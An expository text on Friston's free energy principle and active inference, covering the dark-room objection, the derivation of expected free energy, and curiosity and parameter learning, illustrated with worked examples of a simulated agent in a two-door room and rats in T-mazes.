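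### Surprise relative to a model

Friston answers that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations, H(s), with average surprise under the agent's own model m, H(s | m). In a dark room, only H(s) has to be low. An animal that expects a rich and changing environment will find the room surprising and leave as soon as it can. Some animals evolved in caves, and they will not find the room surprising or try to leave.

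In a small example, two agents observe either darkness or light at each moment. The first expects darkness 10% of the time, and the second, a cave-dweller, expects it 95% of the time. Each spends a long period in a dark room and another in a varied world that is dark 10% of the time. For the first agent, the surprise is −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats at a moment of darkness and −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats at a moment of light. In the varied world, the first agent's average surprise is 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325 nats.

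| Agent | Place | Entropy of the sensations | Mismatch with the model | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects darkness 10% of the time | Dark room | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Expects darkness 10% of the time | Varied world | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Expects darkness 95% of the time | Dark room | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Expects darkness 95% of the time | Varied world | 0.325 | 2.376 | 2.701 |

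The first agent finds the dark room about seven times as surprising as the varied world, although the room's sensations have no entropy. The cave-dweller finds the varied world more surprising than the dark room.

Friston calls the average an entropy, but strictly it is a cross-entropy, because the observations come from one distribution and the probabilities that score them come from another. If r(o) is how often an observation really occurs and p(o) is its probability under the model, then

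average surprise = −Σₒ r(o) × ln p(o) = H(r) + KL(r ‖ p)

The KL term is the mismatch in the table. Cross-entropy equals entropy only when the model matches the world, as in the second row. Treating cross-entropy as entropy omits the mismatch, which is the first agent's only reason to leave.

Defenders have kept to this answer. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) describes the objection as frequent but easy to dismiss in this way. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in a recent book. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 book review, replied that uncertainty is always relative to a model, and that models differ between species and individuals.

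### From the dark room to the lit room

The answer refutes the claim that minimising surprise must lead an agent to the dark room, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want variety. The agent that expects darkness 10% of the time averages 0.325 nats of surprise in the varied world, but it would average only 0.105 in a room where the light never goes out. An agent with a fixed forecast of this kind minimises its average surprise by always receiving the single most probable observation, so it would leave the dark room for a bright one that is just as monotonous.

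Friston replies that the models of animals in a changing world must themselves include wandering from state to state. Suppose the agent expects a cycle of nine hours of light followed by one of darkness, and gives the right observation a probability of 0.95 each hour. Its average surprise is then 0.051 nats an hour in a world that keeps to the cycle. It is 0.346 in a room that is always lit, because the missing hour of darkness is very surprising, and 2.701 in a room that is always dark. The agent now prefers the changing world, but only because someone wrote expectations that favour it into the model, as with its earlier dislike of the dark.

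For the answer to hold, some of those expectations must persist despite contrary experience. By Friston's account, a person who finds the football ground empty stops being surprised on realising that they have come a day early. The occupant of the dark room might likewise come to expect darkness. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) proposes that natural selection supplies innate expectations of this kind, such as an aversion to dehydration.

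### Evolution, niches and an admitted tautology

In the dialogue, Friston says that the model comes from evolution. He counts an animal's body as part of its model. For instance, the wavelengths its eyes respond to amount to an assumption about the light it will meet. Animals with badly fitting models die out, so the survivors expect roughly the conditions in which they can live. He cites a theorem from cybernetics, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An agent that lives in dark rooms can exist only if a body like its own can survive there indefinitely.

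This gives a plausible origin for the priors, and it can be tested by working out an animal's expectations from its history before watching what it does. But if a researcher sees a mouse leave a dark box and concludes from this that it must have expected light, the explanation can't be proved wrong, which is the first half of Thornton's dilemma.

Clark accepts more of the argument than Thornton does. He points out that selection would narrow the choice of models in the robot example, because robots that film badly do not survive. But someone first has to say what the robots are for and over what period to judge them, and Clark sees nothing in the free energy principle that fixes either. Friston replies that the principle does specify the robots' job, which is to minimise free energy over time, and that evolution or a designer would choose the robot with the lowest average free energy out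 of all the possible ones.

The example counts against Friston. MIN2 registers very little surprise and does nothing, yet anyone who wanted film of a football match would scrap it first. Friston could reply that a scrapped robot has not kept its free energy low for long, and he does claim that creatures which stay in unsurprising states only briefly have a higher average surprise. But a short life can be very predictable, so his claim holds only if the average includes time after the creature's death. Someone has to choose how much time to include, so Clark's question about timescale is still open.

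Friston says that each environment has a single best inhabitant. Clark objects that a wood contains many species, each adapted in its own way, and that he does not know what "optimal" could mean there. Friston answers that one could in principle measure the creatures' sensations and rank the creatures by average surprise. But this ranking would not show that a beetle with lower average surprise is better adapted than an owl.

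Clark also doubts, more broadly, how much of the human mind the principle can explain, because people's expectations also depend on accidents of history and on surroundings that earlier generations built. Friston offers an example of what the principle might explain directly. My model of you includes your model of me, which includes my model of you, and a finite brain has to cut this regress short. Clark accepts that some features of the mind may have explanations of this kind, but sees no proof that all of them do.

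When Clark asks whether the principle is a tautology, Friston answers "yes and no". He agrees that creatures which last are, by definition, the ones that avoid surprising states, and he says the tautology is deliberate. He likens it to fitness in biology, where the fit are those that survive. In his view, the principle makes a substantive claim about how creatures avoid surprise. They cannot compute surprise, so they have to minimise free energy, which requires them to infer the causes of their sensations. Thornton is not persuaded that a particular way of bounding surprise could matter to the claim that reducing it prolongs life.

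Friston's comparison with physics is more helpful. The principle of least action does not by itself give the path of any planet, and he says that researchers will likewise have to work out how the free energy principle applies in each case. If so, the evidence has to come from particular models, with priors stated in advance. Critics renewed the charge of triviality after 2018.

### Reasons to leave and ways to search

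*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why an agent that minimises surprise does not seek out an empty environment from the question of what leads it to explore new ones. It answers the first with Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s | m), but that distinction leaves the second unanswered.

If the agent in the two-door room expects darkness 10% of the time, each dark moment carries 2.303 nats of surprise, so by Friston's argument it should leave. Under the rule for action, the agent moves in the direction that brings its sensations closer to its expectations. This worked near the radiator because each step made the agent a little warmer. In the dark, a small step to the left or right changes nothing that the agent sees, so ∂o/∂a is zero, da/dt is zero, and the agent stays where it is. It believes with probability 0.8 that the left door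 is ajar, but the rule only compares the present sensation with the present estimate and makes no use of where a door might lead.

Friston argues in the dialogue that an agent which minimises free energy at every moment also minimises its average free energy over a lifetime. That is true if free energy is as low as it could ever be at each moment. It isn't true of an agent that only takes the best immediate step, because the agent may have to pass through a cold corridor to reach a warm room. The mountain car backed away from its goal only because it had already learned the whole route in training.

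Papers from these years offer some ways round the problem. Friston and colleagues mention in 2009 that an agent could sample the world at random until it found something with low free energy, though their own simulations follow the slope of free energy. *What is value* (2012) describes another solution to the mountain-car problem, in which the agent's priors make resting places away from the goal unstable. The car expects to speed up wherever it is outside the goal, so it keeps moving until it happens to arrive. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013) makes the general point that agents expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not.

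Any of these would get the two-door agent moving, and it would probably find a door by chance eventually. But they add exploration by hand, just as Friston's answer added the dislike of darkness, and they don't make the agent search well. An agent that expects to be moving can meet that expectation by pacing up and down in the dark. To have a reason to use the light switch, it would have to compare its possible actions by how much it was likely to learn about the doors from each, which active inference models began to do from 2013.

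## Choosing policies by expected free energy, 2013 to 2017

Variational free energy depends on an observation, so an agent can calculate it only for what it has already sensed. An agent deciding whether to switch on the light has not yet seen what the light will show. In *Deep temporal models and active inference*, the agent therefore chooses the actions it expects to lead to the least surprise.

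An agent that chose the policy with the lowest average F over its predicted observations would sit in the dark. After perfect inference F equals surprise, and the average surprise of an agent's own predictions is their entropy. Suppose the two-door agent has not yet felt a draught and gives each door a probability of 0.5. If it sits, it is certain to observe darkness, so the entropy is zero. If it presses the switch or walks to a door, two observations are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. To do anything but sit, the agent needs something to compare its predictions with, such as a distribution over what it wants to observe.

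### Bringing likely outcomes closer to desired ones

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* used such a distribution in 2013. It scores a policy by how far the outcomes that the policy is likely to produce diverge from the outcomes that the agent desires. If q(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under policy π, and C(o) is its desired probability, the value of the policy is

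−KL(q ‖ C) = H(q) + Σₒ q(o | π) × ln C(o)

The sum on the right is expected utility, with the utility of an outcome defined as the logarithm of its desired probability. Classical decision theory maximises this sum alone. The entropy term H(q) favours policies that could end in several ways. If one outcome is much more desirable than the rest, utility dominates and the agent heads for it, but if several are about equally desirable, the agent tries to visit them all. The paper suggests this is why people enjoy variety more when buying a chocolate bar than when buying a car.

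But entropy measures variety, not information. If the light in the two-door room were replaced with a lamp that projects a picture of one door ajar, picked at random, the agent would expect each picture with probability 0.5, just as it expects each view with the real light. The 2013 formula would therefore score the lamp and the real light equally, although only the real light would help the agent find the way out.

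Friston's group dealt with this in 2015 by adding a term for the information about hidden states that a policy is expected to provide. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) then built the new score into a full account of perception, planning and learning, and added a hypothesis about how neurons carry them out.

### The model that the agent plans with

The 2017 agent's model has a finite number of states, observations and actions, so arrays of probabilities can represent all of it. Researchers label these arrays with letters. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes free software that builds an agent from such arrays.

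| Array | What it holds | In the two-door room |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | The probability of each observation in each state | At the left door, if it is ajar, the agent observes the outside with probability 1 |
| B, the transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Pressing the switch lights the room and leaves the doors as they were |
| C, the preferences | The probability of each observation in the distribution that the agent wants | Outside 0.60, each lit view 0.14, darkness 0.10, bump 0.02 |
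| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | The agent is in the dark, with 0.5 for each door |
| E, the habits | The probability of each policy before the agent considers its consequences | The same for every policy |

The room has eight states, because the agent can be in the dark, in the light, at the left door or at the right door, and either door can be the one ajar. Leaving the draught aside, there are five possible observations, so A has five rows and eight columns, and each column sums to 1. B has an eight-by-eight table for each of the four actions.

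C serves the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning. *Generalised free energy and active inference* treats reward as the log probability of an observation under C, so observations that are more probable under C are more rewarding. The agent therefore has two distributions over the same observations. It uses A and B to predict what an action will bring, and C to judge how desirable that is. Friston and his co-authors count C as part of the generative model and describe behaviour as fulfilling "optimistic predictions", while van Oostrum and colleagues keep C separate from the model.

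Heins and colleagues explain that preferences affect the agent only when it chooses a policy, because only future observations are still uncertain. Preferences therefore do not distort what the agent perceives. An agent that would rather be outside doesn't conclude that it is outside when it has just bumped into a door.

Only the ratios between preferences matter. The outside is six times as probable as darkness under C, which makes it ln 6, or 1.79 nats, more attractive. Information is also measured in nats, so the agent can add it to preference without a conversion factor. The choice of numbers in C therefore also determines how much information counts against preference. If one observation is half as probable under C as another, 0.693 nats of information make up the difference.

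### Deriving expected free energy

In variational free energy, the agent averages ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) over its beliefs about states, for the one observation it has received. To get expected free energy, G, it averages over the observations that it predicts as well. It also splits p(o, s) into the probability of the state given the observation and the probability of the observation, and uses C(o) for the probability of the observation:

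G(π) = Σₒ Σₛ q(o, s | π) × [ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) − ln C(o)]

Here q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the state under the policy, which it obtains by applying B to its present beliefs. Multiplying the forecast by the likelihood in A gives q(o, s | π). The logarithms that involve states combine into a KL divergence, which leaves

G(π) = −Σₒ q(o | π) × ln C(o) − Σₒ q(o | π) × KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))

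The average of ln C(o) is the policy's pragmatic value, the same expected utility as in the 2013 formula. The average KL divergence is its epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects the new observation to change its beliefs. G subtracts both, so a policy with more of either has a lower G and is better. Many papers call pragmatic value "extrinsic value" and epistemic value "intrinsic value" or "information gain".

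A second form follows from Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of q(s | o, π) to q(s | π) equals the ratio of p(o | s) to q(o | π). Putting the second ratio in place of the first gives

G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ C(o)) + Σₛ q(s | π) × H[p(o | s)]

The KL term, called risk, measures how far predicted observations diverge from preferred ones, as the 2013 formula already did. The remaining term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the state. Risk corresponds to the complexity term in variational free energy, and ambiguity to its accuracy term with the sign reversed. Da Costa and colleagues give switching on a light in the dark as an example of reducing ambiguity.

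Friston and his co-authors use this form to describe an agent with no preferences. It avoids closing its eyes, because it would know in advance what it would see and so learn nothing. It also avoids a noisy discotheque, where its sensations would vary a great deal but it would learn little from them about what is going on. This directly answers the friends who told Friston in 2009 that they should close their eyes, although it relies on a different quantity from the one they objected to.

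The two forms give the same number under two conditions. The agent must update its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, using the same likelihood with which it makes its forecasts. In larger models it can only approximate, and the 2017 derivation marks the step where it swaps the true posterior over future states for the agent's own as approximate. The preferences must also be about observations. Da Costa and colleagues show that if they are about states, the risk is larger by

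Σₒ q(o | π) × KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ p(s | o))

where p(s | o) is the posterior that the agent would hold if it started from the preferred distribution over states. Suppose the agent would like the left door to be the one ajar, at odds of four to one. If it sits in the dark, its beliefs stay at 0.5 for each door, which is 0.223 nats away from what it would like. Risk over states includes this amount. Risk over observations does not, because darkness looks the same whichever door is ajar. The extra term vanishes when each observation settles what the state is.

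### One decision in the two-door room

Before the agent has felt a draught, it expects to see each lit view with probability 0.5 if it presses the switch. Both views have a preference C of 0.14, so the average of −ln C is 1.966. Whichever view it sees, its belief in one door rises from 0.5 to 1, a divergence of 0.693. G is therefore 1.966 − 0.693 = 1.273.

If the agent walks left, it is equally likely to get outside (−ln 0.60 = 0.511) or to bump into the door (−ln 0.02 = 3.912), for an average of 2.211. Either outcome reveals which door is ajar, because a bump means it must be the other one. The information gain is therefore ln 2 = 0.693, and G is 2.211 − 0.693 = 1.518. Walking right gives the same G.

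| Action | Average of −ln C | Expected information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.122 |
| Press the switch | 1.966 | 0.693 | 1.273 | 0.342 |
| Walk left | 2.211 | 0.693 | 1.518 | 0.268 |
| Walk right | 2.211 | 0.693 | 1.518 | 0.268 |

The last column comes from a rule explained below. Adding risk and ambiguity gives the same scores. Each state in this room produces only one observation, so ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk. For the switch, the risk is the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from the preferences (0.14, 0.14), which is ln (0.5 / 0.14) = 1.273.

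On preferences alone, the agent would still press the switch, because it likes a lit view slightly better than darkness and much better than a bump. The table therefore does not show that curiosity causes the choice. Counting information only widens the gap between the switch and sitting. Information would change the decision if the preference for each lit view were lowered to 0.12 and the preference for darkness were raised to 0.14. On preferences alone, the agent would then sit, which scores 1.966 against 2.120 for the switch and 2.211 for a walk. When the agent also counts information, the switch's score falls to 1.427 and the agent presses it.

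The same calculation works when the light is an imperfect guide. If the light shows the right door only 80% of the time, the agent expects to learn 0.193 nats instead of 0.693, and the switch scores 1.773, so walking is better. If the light shows a door at random, like the lamp with the pictures, the switch has no epistemic value and scores 1.966. Risk is 1.273 in all three cases, so the 2013 formula gives them the same score. The newer scores differ because ambiguity rises from 0 with a perfect guide to 0.500 with an 80% guide and 0.693 with a random one.

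### When the agent sits and when it leaves

Changing the agent's beliefs or preferences changes what it does, as these values of G show.

| Preferences | Belief in "left" | Sit | Switch | Walk left | Walk right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 2.303 | 1.273 | 1.518 | 1.518 |
| As above | 0.8 | 2.303 | 1.466 | 0.691 | 2.731 |
| As above | 1 | 2.303 | 1.966 | 0.511 | 3.912 |
| 0.2 for every observation | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
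| 0.2 for every observation | 1 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Darkness 0.9, all others 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 2.996 |

A single draught from the left raises the belief to 0.8, and walking left then scores much better than using the switch. With these preferences, walking becomes the better choice early, at a belief of about 0.57, because a mistaken walk leads only to an unpleasant bump, from which the agent learns as much as it would from the light. An agent that disliked bumps more would keep using the light until its belief was stronger. Once the agent is certain of the left door, it can learn nothing more about the doors, so only its preferences make the scores differ.

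With flat preferences, the agent chooses actions only for the information they provide. It will press the switch or try a door, choosing arbitrarily between them, but it will not sit. Once it knows which door is ajar, all four actions tie, and it has no more reason to go outside than to stay. Epistemic value can get the agent to explore, but C must favour the outside to make it go through the door and stay out.

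The agent in the last row strongly prefers darkness, like the cave-dweller in Friston's reply to Thornton, and it sits. The information it could gain by exploring doesn't outweigh this preference, because learning which of two doors is ajar is worth at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the four other observations share the remaining preference equally, the agent chooses to sit whenever darkness has more than one third of the total.

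Expected free energy therefore improves on the earlier answer to the dark-room objection without replacing it. The agent no longer needs to expect to wander about, because it can work out which actions would be informative. It still needs preferences that do not favour the dark too strongly, and the formula for G does not specify where those come from.

### Turning scores into actions

The agent converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

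P(π) = exp(−γ × G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ × G(π′))

The sum runs over all the policies π′ that the agent is considering. The number γ is a precision that sets how much weight the agent gives to differences in G. It plays a similar role to an inverse variance, but it is not one here. With γ = 1, the two-door agent has the probabilities in the first table. It is most likely to press the switch, but about two times in three it does something else. With γ = 4, the probability of pressing the switch rises to 0.566, while the probability of each walk falls to 0.212 and that of sitting falls to 0.009. With γ = 0, the agent ignores G and picks each action with probability 0.25.

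In the 2017 theory, this rule is a prior belief that the agent has about its own behaviour. The agent expects to follow policies with low G, infers which policy it is probably following, and acts accordingly. From 2020, researchers disputed whether the free energy principle justifies such a belief. The agent also infers γ. When its observations shift its beliefs towards policies with low G, γ rises and its choices become more consistent. Friston and colleagues link γ to the neurotransmitter dopamine, as they do the precision of the mountain car's expectations.

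Habits multiply each policy's weight by E(π), so P(π) is proportional to E(π) × exp(−γ × G(π)). If the agent has a habit of walking left, with E = 0.7 for that policy and 0.1 for each of the others, then at γ = 1 it walks left with probability 0.72, even though the switch has a better score. Some versions add a term for how well each policy explains past observations. Van Oostrum and colleagues find that this term matters only in special cases, when habits make certain future actions more likely after certain past ones.

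The agent repeats four operations at every step:

1. It receives an observation.
2. It updates its beliefs about the present state, using the likelihood and the transitions.
3. It forecasts the states and observations that each policy would bring, and calculates G for each policy.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a policy and carries out the first action.

In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent then discards the rest of the policy and starts again. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent instead adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. An agent that plans only one step ahead therefore always takes the action with the lowest G when habits are equal.

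Suppose the two-door agent presses the switch and sees the left door ajar. Its belief in "left" goes to 1, and it recalculates the scores. Walking left now scores 0.511. Staying put scores 1.966, because the room is lit and the agent would keep looking at the same door. Walking right scores 3.912. The agent will most probably walk left, and at a high precision it is almost certain to.

Scoring every policy soon takes a lot of computation. With four actions, there are more than a million policies of ten steps. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent can stop evaluating a policy once its score is far worse than the best one, as people seem to do when they imagine a plan and reach a step that brings a large loss. They accept that this will not be enough for long plans, and suggest models with several levels, in which a slow plan at a higher level sets the task for short plans below it.

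### The T-maze

In the 2017 paper, a simulated rat has two moves in the T-maze, so it can visit the cue before choosing an arm. Even the correct arm is empty one time in fifty. Friston and colleagues set the utility of a reward at 3, of its absence at −3 and of everything else at 0, so under C the rat expects a reward about 20 times as often as a neutral observation.

On the first trial, the rat goes to the cue and then to the arm that the cue indicates. Its preferences alone don't favour the cue over an arm chosen at random, since both have an average utility of zero, with 3 and −3 equally likely for the arm. The cue is favoured because it provides more information, 0.693 nats compared with 0.595 for an arm. An arm also provides information because finding a reward there, or not finding one, shows where the reward is, with a small chance of error. The cue has another advantage in this set-up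 because four of the rat's ten policies begin with it, while only one goes directly to each arm.

The rat scores each fixed sequence of moves by adding up the scores of the separate steps, without allowing for what it will have learned on the way. It therefore does not foresee using the cue to find the reward. In the worked example of van Oostrum and colleagues, the agent's most probable policy before it moves is to go to the cue and stay there (0.091), ahead of going to the cue and then to a particular arm (0.083). This happens because the sum counts the cue's information twice. The mistake does no harm, because the agent recalculates the scores when it reaches the cue, and by then there is nothing left to learn. In the 2017 maze, the indicated arm then has an expected utility of 2.88, against zero for staying, so the rat goes in.

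In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) separated the score into its components to see what each one does. They ran three agents through 50 trials of the same maze, with a utility of 6 for finding the cheese and −6 for missing it. None could learn from one trial to the next.

| What the agent optimised | What it did |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Went to the cue and then to the cheese on every trial |
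| Information gain only | Went to the cue, then stayed there or returned to the centre |
| Expected utility only | Stayed in the centre or went to the cue with equal probability, then chose an arm, guessing if it had not seen the cue |

The agent that sought only information behaved like the two-door agent with flat preferences. Sajid and colleagues remark that it "gets bored" as soon as it has seen the cue. The agent that sought only cheese used the cue well when it happened to go there, but had no reason to seek it out. Only the agent with both terms reliably collected the cheese.

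This shows what the terms do when agents score fixed sequences of moves, as all three did here. It does not establish that an agent needs a separate value for information, because an agent that could plan to "visit the cue, then enter whichever arm it shows" would go to the cue just to get the cheese.

Whatever the agent optimises, its model must also represent uncertainty about where the reward is. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* points out that an agent that doesn't know the reward might be in either arm has no incentive to look at the cue. It would go straight to an arm and, at least on its early trials, miss the reward half the time.

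In 2017, Friston and colleagues simulated a rat that could learn where the reward was likely to be. Over 32 trials, they switched the reward between the arms at first and then left it in the same place. For about 20 trials the rat visited the cue first. After that it was confident enough to go straight to the reward, which gave it the reward for two time steps instead of one. On trial 12 it followed the cue and found no reward, which had a one-in-fifty chance of happening, and for a while it was less confident in its actions.

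The rat's simulated reaction times also became shorter once it stopped visiting the cue. These were the computer's processing times. The program skipped any policy whose relative probability had fallen to 1/128 or less, so a confident rat had fewer policies to evaluate.

The precision γ also changed over the trials. On the first trial it dipped when the rat reached the cue and jumped when it found the reward. Within a few trials it also rose at the cue. Recordings of dopamine neurons show a similar shift, from the reward to the signal that predicts it, as an animal learns. The researchers already knew of those recordings. Between the first trial and the last, the rat revised its initial beliefs, D, by counting where each trial had begun, while the formula for G and the preferences stayed the same.

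## Learning the model and the preferences from experience

Within one stay in the two-door room, the posterior after each draught is the prior for the next. Posteriors also become priors on a slower timescale, from one episode to the next. Each time the agent wakes in the room, a different door may be ajar, so its belief about the doors goes back to 0.5. But what it has learned about how draughts and light switches behave still applies, so it can keep those beliefs.

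### Counting successes and failures

Suppose the light switch now turns on the light with a fixed probability w, which the agent does not know. The agent can keep track of w with two counts, one for "works" and one for "fails". The probability it expects is the first count divided by the total. It starts with counts of (1, 1), which give 0.5. If the switch works three times in a row, the counts become (4, 1), and the agent starts the next episode expecting the switch to work with probability 0.8.

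Counts like these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. For two outcomes with counts a and b, the agent's belief about w has the density

p(w) ∝ wᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − w)ᵇ⁻¹

With counts of (1, 1), every value of w is equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by w after a success and by 1 − w after a failure, which amounts to adding 1 to the matching count. The starting counts therefore work like observations the agent has already made. An agent that started from (10, 10) would also expect w to be 0.5, but three successes would move its estimate only to 13/23, or 0.57.

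Da Costa and colleagues apply this rule to the whole likelihood array A, with a set of counts for each hidden state. At the end of an episode, the agent adds one count for each of its observations. If it is unsure which state produced an observation, it divides the count between the states according to its beliefs. The updated counts are the prior for the next episode. The rule resembles Hebbian plasticity, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together.

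Splitting counts in proportion to belief can make an agent too confident. Suppose it starts with even odds on which of two doors is ajar, and has counts of 4 for draughts from the ajar side and 1 for draughts from the other side. A draught from the left raises its belief in the left door to 0.8, so it adds 0.8 to the first count and 0.2 to the second. If it never finds out which door was ajar, its estimate of the draught's reliability stays at 0.8, but the total count has grown from 5 to 6 without any new evidence about reliability. With even odds on the doors, a left draught was equally likely however reliable draughts are, so the agent has to check the doors to learn about that reliability.

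The totals also never shrink, so an experienced agent reacts slowly when the world changes. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) describes a third process, slower than inference and counting, in which the agent simplifies its model between episodes by removing parts that the evidence does not support.

Habits can also come from counts. In the earlier example, a habit of walking left had a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three actions had 0.1. An agent that starts with one count per action and then walks left six times gets these probabilities, whether or not the walks took it outside. *Active inference and learning* adds more flexible policies to the theory's fixed sequences of actions. These policies are rules that assign an action to each state, like those that dynamic programming produces.

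### A reason to press the switch again

An agent that is unsure about w can expect to learn something from the next press. Expected free energy then has a second kind of epistemic value, which the literature calls novelty, to distinguish it from information about hidden states, or salience:

G = −(pragmatic value) − (salience) − (novelty)

Novelty is the KL divergence of the updated belief about w from the current one, averaged over the possible outcomes. From counts of (1, 1), a success would change the density of w from 1 to 2w, a divergence of ln 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats. A failure would shift the belief by the same amount in the other direction, so the novelty of a press is 0.193 nats. From counts of (4, 1), a success would give a divergence of only 0.023 nats and a failure 0.326 nats. The agent expects these outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the novelty falls to 0.084 nats.

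Novelty can decide what the agent does. In this example, the preferences are those in the earlier table, except that a bump is slightly worse (0.015 instead of 0.02) and the outside is slightly better (0.605 instead of 0.60), and the agent has not felt a draught. If the switch fails, the agent stays in the dark and learns nothing about the doors.

| Counts for the switch | G of pressing, without novelty | Novelty | G of pressing | G of walking to a door |
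|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.788 | 0.193 | 1.595 | 1.658 |
| (4, 1) | 1.479 | 0.084 | 1.395 | 1.658 |

With counts of (1, 1), the agent presses the switch to see what happens if it values novelty, and walks if it doesn't. After three successes, pressing the switch is the better choice even for an agent that ignores novelty, because it now trusts the switch to show the doors.

### Two kinds of curiosity in a maze

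*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) uses simulations to separate the two kinds of information. In the first task, a simulated rat chooses between a maze arm that always holds a small reward and one that holds either a large reward or nothing. The rat does not know the odds in the risky arm and starts with a count of only 0.25 for each outcome. Because these counts are so small, the first visit is very informative, worth 0.429 nats by the formula above.

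When the true probability of the large reward was 0.5, the rat mostly chose the risky arm for about ten trials, learned the odds and then settled on the safe arm. When the probability was 0.75, it kept returning to the risky arm. Without novelty in its score, a rat with very consistent choices never discovered that the risky arm was better. At even odds, the risky arm has an expected utility of 1 and the safe arm has 2, so the rat had no reason to try the risky arm. A rat that chose more randomly eventually found out by accident.

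In a second task, the rat knew that the risky arm paid off either 75% or 25% of the time, and a cue showed which applied. When the odds changed at random from trial to trial, the rat visited the cue first nearly every time. When they stayed the same, it stopped visiting the cue after about a third of the 32 trials.

The researchers then compared three agents, one curious only about parameters, one curious only about hidden states, and one that merely behaved more randomly.

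| Task | Which agents did well |
|---|---|
| Unknown odds, no cue | The parameter-curious agent, if the risky arm was good; it had no advantage if the risky arm was bad |
| Odds that change every trial, with a cue | The state-curious agent |
| Constant odds, with a cue | Both curious agents, about equally |

The researchers designed each task to suit a particular kind of curiosity, so the results provide little evidence of which kind animals have. But they show that an agent can have one kind without the other. It can readily look at cues and still never try an arm whose odds it doesn't know.

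### Models shaped by goals

An agent's preferences also affect what it learns, because they affect where it goes. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) simulates a bacterium looking for food. The bacterium senses only whether the concentration of a chemical rises or falls in the direction it faces, and it can either run forward or tumble into a new direction. It prefers rising concentrations but has to learn the effects of running and tumbling. The paper compares agents that learned while pursuing the preference, seeking novelty, doing both, or acting at random.

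The agents that did both learned to reach the food in the fewest steps, although their models were less accurate than those of the purely curious and random agents. They had learned mostly about running up the gradient. When the researchers reversed the preference, the agents learned mostly about running down it.

Of the agents that only pursued the preference, 36% could not approach the food at all after 4,000 steps of learning, and extending the learning to 10,000 steps did not help. In one failed model, the agent wrongly believed that tumbling was the better way to keep facing up the gradient, so it tumbled constantly and never collected the evidence that would have corrected this belief. The researchers call this a "bad bootstrap". When they made an agent with a similarly faulty model seek novelty as well, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling.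 Then it tried running and discovered its mistake.

None of the agents that learned by acting at random got stuck either, and in this small world their models were as accurate as those of the purely curious agents. Directed curiosity had a clear advantage in accuracy only when Tschantz and colleagues tested a model with many more states.

### Planning while learning

Recent work has had to resolve a conflict between learning and novelty. Agents usually keep their beliefs about parameters separate from their beliefs about states and observations so that they can update by simple counting. But Waldeck (2026) points out in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* that this removes novelty from the objective. If the two sets of beliefs are independent, imagining that the switch works doesn't change the agent's beliefs about w, so the agent expects to learn nothing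 from pressing the switch.

Waldeck's solution gives each step of an imagined plan its own copy of the current counts. The agent can work out how one imagined outcome would change a copy, but its real counts change only after real observations. However, novelty doesn't decline along the plan, so the agent can count the same discovery at several steps. It relies on replanning after each move to limit this error.

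Waldeck tested the method in two grid mazes. In the first, the agent had to learn what it would observe in each cell. A short route led through fog, where observations were unreliable, and a longer one passed cells that were easy to recognise. An agent with the full objective reached the goal in about 96 of 100 episodes, compared with 81 for one that planned only for its preferences. In the second maze, the agent had to learn where its moves would take it. The full agent took a safe but unfamiliar detour in all 300 episodes, while the other always took a direct route that worked about half the time.

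One of Waldeck's control agents behaved much like the occupant of the dark room. It avoided ambiguous observations but had no novelty term to reward it for finding out more. Every cell it had not visited looked ambiguous, so in every episode of the first maze it kept walking into the wall next to its starting point. Waldeck also lists conditions that must hold for the method to help, such as that exploration is not fatal and that the unknown area is small enough for the agent to finish exploring it.

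### Growing used to the dark

Neacsu and colleagues note that counts can represent any of the arrays in the agent's model, including its preferences. This creates a difficulty for Friston's answer to the dark-room objection, which is that an animal leaves the room because it expects a varied, well-lit world.

Suppose the agent that expects darkness 10% of the time stores this expectation as counts of 1 for darkness and 9 for light, and updates them like its other counts. Someone then locks both doors and cuts off the electricity for 90 steps.

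| Dark steps | Counts (dark, light) | Surprise of darkness, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | 2.303 |
| 10 | (11, 9) | 0.598 |
| 30 | (31, 9) | 0.255 |
| 90 | (91, 9) | 0.094 |

By the end, light would surprise the agent far more than darkness (2.408 nats). If someone then unlocked the doors, minimising surprise would give the agent a reason to stay, because it has learned to prefer darkness.

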